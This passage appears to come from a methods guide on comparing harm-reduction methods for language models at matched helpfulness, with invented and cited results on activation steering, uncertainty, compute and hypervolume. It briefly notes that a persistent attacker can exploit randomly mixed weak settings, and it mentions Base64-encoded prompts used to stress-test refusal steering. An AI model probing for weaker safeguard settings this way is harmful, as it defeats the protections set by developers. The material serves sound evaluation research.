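In this invented example, researchers test method A at three settings and method B at two. Harm is the share of harmful responses, and helpfulness is an average score from 0 to 1.

| Method and setting | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 8% | 0.90 |
| A, medium (default) | 5% | 0.84 |
| A, strong | 3% | 0.70 |
| B, weak | 7% | 0.88 |
| B, strong (default) | 2% | 0.60 |

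At the default settings, A has a harm rate of 5% and B has 2%, so B looks safer. But B's default gives up much more helpfulness. For a comparison at a helpfulness of 0.84, B's harm rate has to come from a straight line between its two points:

7% − (0.88 − 0.84)/(0.88 − 0.60) × 5% ≈ 6.3%.

At the same helpfulness, A's harm rate is 5%, so A is better. A is also better at a helpfulness of 0.70, with a harm rate of 3% compared with about 3.8% for B. The two methods tie at a helpfulness of 0.88, with a harm rate of 7%.

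A developer could achieve the average results on the straight line by randomly assigning each request to B's weak or strong setting. If 86% of requests use the weak setting and 14% use the strong one, average helpfulness is 0.86 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.60, or about 0.84, and average harm is 0.86 × 7% + 0.14 × 2%, or 6.3%. A mix of 36% weak and 64% strong gives the line's values at a helpfulness of 0.70.

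An intermediate setting of B might do better than the mixture. If it had a harm rate of 4.5% at a helpfulness of 0.84, B would win there. The line shows only what B can achieve with the settings already tested, and in this example B has been tested at one fewer setting than A. The next step would be to test B at an intermediate strength.

Mixing two settings gives a straight line between their results only for metrics that are averaged over requests. Perplexity calculated over all tokens together is a geometric mean, so an equal mix of text with perplexities of 10 and 40 has a perplexity of 20, not 25. The KL divergence of a mixture is never higher than the average for its parts and is usually lower. A random mix also protects less against repeated requests, because a persistent attacker will soon reach the weaker setting. A developer may therefore prefer a single intermediate setting even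 if its averages are no better.

### A steering study with one strength

Matching can greatly change how real results look. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that changes a model's behavior by adjusting selected internal features. They asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions while steering the models toward each of 14 behaviors, such as being humorous or concise. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer showed the behavior. In the control condition, they asked the questions without steering.

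| Model | Condition | Behavior score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Control | 2.78 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Written instruction | 2.98 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B | Control | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Written instruction | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than the written instruction did, but accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on the small model and 13.5 points lower on the large one. Sprejer and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but they tested Auto Steer only at its vendor's recommended strength and note that weaker settings might preserve more accuracy.

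Mixing steered and unsteered answers gives a rough comparison at equal behavior scores. On the large model, using Auto Steer for 4% of answers and no steering for the rest would match the instruction's behavior score of 3.11, with an accuracy of about 85.0%. The instruction's accuracy lead shrinks from 13.5 points to 1.9 because the instruction had hardly changed the large model's behavior. On the small model, a mix with 36% Auto Steer would match the instruction's behavior score with an accuracy of about 57.7%, still 8.5 points below the instruction's. The study therefore gives good evidence that the instruction works better on the small model, but for the large model it mostly shows that a strong intervention lowers accuracy more than a very weak one.

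### Report uncertainty across prompts and seeds

In the invented example, A's lead at a helpfulness of 0.84 is 1.3 percentage points. Suppose the researchers tested each setting on 500 prompts, with one response per prompt. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain A's lead. They would need about 2,300 prompts per setting for the lead to be twice its standard error. Using the same prompts for both methods usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because hard prompts then affect both.

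Errors in the helpfulness score matter too, because they shift the point at which the methods are compared. Between A's weak and medium settings, harm rises by half a percentage point for every 0.01 of helpfulness, so an error of 0.02 in helpfulness would move the matched harm rate by one percentage point. One way to account for both sources of error is to resample the test prompts with replacement many times, recomputing both curves and the matched difference each time to see how much the difference varies.

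For a fixed total number of responses, using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average harm rate than drawing more responses per prompt. Suppose one prompt in ten has a 50% chance of a harmful response and the rest have none, so the average is 5%. One response to each of 500 prompts gives a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, while five responses to each of 100 prompts give about 1.7.

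Identifying which prompts are dangerous still requires repeated responses, generated with different random seeds. Larsen calculated that a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions.

Error bars usually cover only some of the uncertainty. Those on the value filter's trade-off curves show variation across 500 prompts, but not how much the curves would move if the researchers retrained the value estimator on new samples. Retraining it several times would take a lot of compute, but two or three runs would be enough to reveal a large effect.

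### Count the computation

A fair comparison should account for computation as well as lost helpfulness. It should compare methods at similar amounts of computation or show how much the extra computation improves the results. The RAD results combine settings that require very different amounts. Raising the number of candidates per step from 20 to 50 roughly doubles the total computation for GPT-2 Large, but toxicity hardly fell and the text became less fluent.

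On GPT-2 Large, RAD could fairly be compared with best-of-3 sampling using the same reward model. Generating and scoring three responses takes about 4.8 billion operations per token of final text, almost exactly as many as RAD with 20 candidates. The two methods no longer match on LLaMA 65B, where best-of-3 would still triple the computation but RAD adds only 3%.

The count should also include the responses generated for training. Einbinder and colleagues sampled between 80,000 and 120,000 responses to train each value estimator. This would add about 1% to the number of generated responses for a service that answers ten million requests, but would roughly double it for one that answers 100,000. Waiting time and memory need separate figures, because best-of-n can generate its responses in parallel, whereas CARE has to finish one attempt before it starts the next.

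### Four ways to summarize a curve

Reasonable ways of summarizing two curves can give different verdicts on which method is better. In the invented example, suppose A's three settings have KL divergences of 2, 6 and 15 nats per response, and B's two settings have 1 and 5. The table compares the methods in several ways.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at a helpfulness of 0.84 | 5% | 6.3% | A |
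| Harm at a KL divergence of 5 nats | 5.75% | 2% | B |
| Area, with a reference point based on A and B | 1.50 | 1.35 | A |
| Area, after adding a useless third method | 7.37 | 7.84 | B |
| Helpfulness of the best tested setting with at most 4% harm | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Helpfulness of the best tested setting with at most 2.5% harm | None qualifies | 0.60 | B |

Comparing methods at matched helpfulness gives the best summary when users care about helpfulness and researchers can measure it well. The result still depends on the judge and on which side effect the researchers choose to match. Yang and colleagues measured a range of side effects, including lost fluency, knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, and found that the ranking of methods changed with the side effect measured. A method called A-PSR beat prompting on a score that combined the target concept, relevance and fluency, but lost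 that clear advantage when the researchers included the other side effects.

Which method is less harmful can also depend on the level of helpfulness. Suppose a still stronger setting of A has a harm rate of 2.5% and a helpfulness of 0.50. The curves then cross at a helpfulness of about 0.65, with A less harmful above that level and B less harmful below it. Neither method is better overall, so the useful result is the crossing point. A developer who needs a helpfulness of at least 0.70 should choose A, while one who cannot accept a harm rate above 2% should choose B.

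Comparing methods at matched KL divergence requires no judge of quality, and KL divergence captures changes that no benchmark covers. In the example, B reduces harmful outputs more than A at the same small divergence from the base model. But A can diverge further with less damage to helpfulness, perhaps because it mostly changes wording.

KL divergence also penalizes methods that remove randomness. If greedy decoding writes 100 tokens that each had a probability of 0.7, its KL divergence for that prompt is −100 × ln 0.7, or about 36 nats, even if the text is ordinary. The measure suits a developer who wants to preserve the base model's whole range of behavior, but it is less useful to someone who needs only one good answer.

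The area under a trade-off curve summarizes a method's results across all its settings in one number. It is called hypervolume when there may be more than two measures. The area includes every combination of scores that is no better than some point on the curve and no worse than a chosen reference point. *PARM* (2025) uses hypervolume to compare methods that balance several goals during decoding. It is convenient for comparing many methods across many datasets, and it suits cases where different users will want different settings.

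However, the result depends on the reference point. One rule, used in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), takes the worst value of each measure across all the methods and makes it worse by a tenth of the range. For A and B alone, this gives a reference point of 8.6% harm and a helpfulness of 0.57, and A has the larger area. Adding a third method with 10% harm and a helpfulness of 0 moves the reference point to 10.8% and −0.09. B then has the larger area, although A and B have not changed, because the more distant reference point gives more weight to B's extreme setting. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the same effect in general terms.

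A reference point that is too close causes the opposite problem. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) points out that any result beyond it adds nothing to the score, so a weak method can score zero however much it improves.

Changes in the rate of a rare harm can have little effect on the area. With a reference point of 100% harm, halving the harm rate from 2% to 1% at the same helpfulness increases the area by only about 1%. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) explains that rescaling the harm axis would not change the ranking, because it multiplies every area by the same factor. Moving the reference point closer to the measured harm rates, or plotting harm on a logarithmic scale, would give small rates more weight.

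The areas in the table include mixtures of tested settings. The usual definition of area counts only the tested points, which puts methods with few settings at a disadvantage. With the first reference point, using that definition would cut B's area from 1.35 to 0.65 but A's only from 1.50 to 1.27. Average harm over an agreed range of helpfulness is easier to interpret than area. For helpfulness between 0.70 and 0.88, average harm is 4.4% for A and 5.4% for B.

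### One setting fixed in advance

A deployed system usually runs at one setting, and its developer cannot retune it for each request. The fairest test for such a system is to choose the setting on separate data and keep it fixed for every measurement. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a strength for each of four activation-steering methods on held-out data and kept it for all later tests, including prompts with distracting roles and questions in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters, digits and symbols.

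A method had to pass three tests: produce the intended behavior reliably, lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy on unrelated tasks, and keep at least 80% of its behavior score under the most difficult change to the prompt. Ding and colleagues reported pass-or-fail results on all three tests for two of the methods, CAA and ITI, with refusal as the intended behavior. Neither passed the behavior test on any of the four models. CAA passed the accuracy test on all four, and ITI failed it on all four.

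Choosing the strength that maximized the intended behavior, regardless of accuracy, favors strong settings and explains part of this outcome. On Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA and ITI reached the same behavior score of 0.77, but CAA slightly improved accuracy on unrelated tasks while ITI lowered it by 11 points. CAA is clearly better at those settings, but a slightly weaker ITI might still have passed the accuracy test with little loss of control. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single setting does not capture the full trade-off. The search was also uneven, with 9 candidate strengths for CAA and 14 for each of the other methods.

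Pass marks can also produce odd results. The only combination that passed the robustness test was CAA on Gemma 7B, whose behavior score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 with Base64 questions, or 83% of its original score. CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51, or 66%, and failed, even though its final score was higher. Each question had two options, so both final scores are about what guessing would give. Gemma passed only because its original score was already closer to that level.

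A setting chosen using one kind of prompt may have different effects on another. Yang and colleagues tuned strengths on English prompts and then tested the smaller Gemma model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of the 13 methods, steering made the answers less relevant to the question than it had in English. With one method, FLAS, the gain in the target concept also fell from 1.06 to 0.47 on a two-point scale. A developer who serves several languages would need to measure harm and helpfulness in each of them at the chosen setting, without retuning it between tests.
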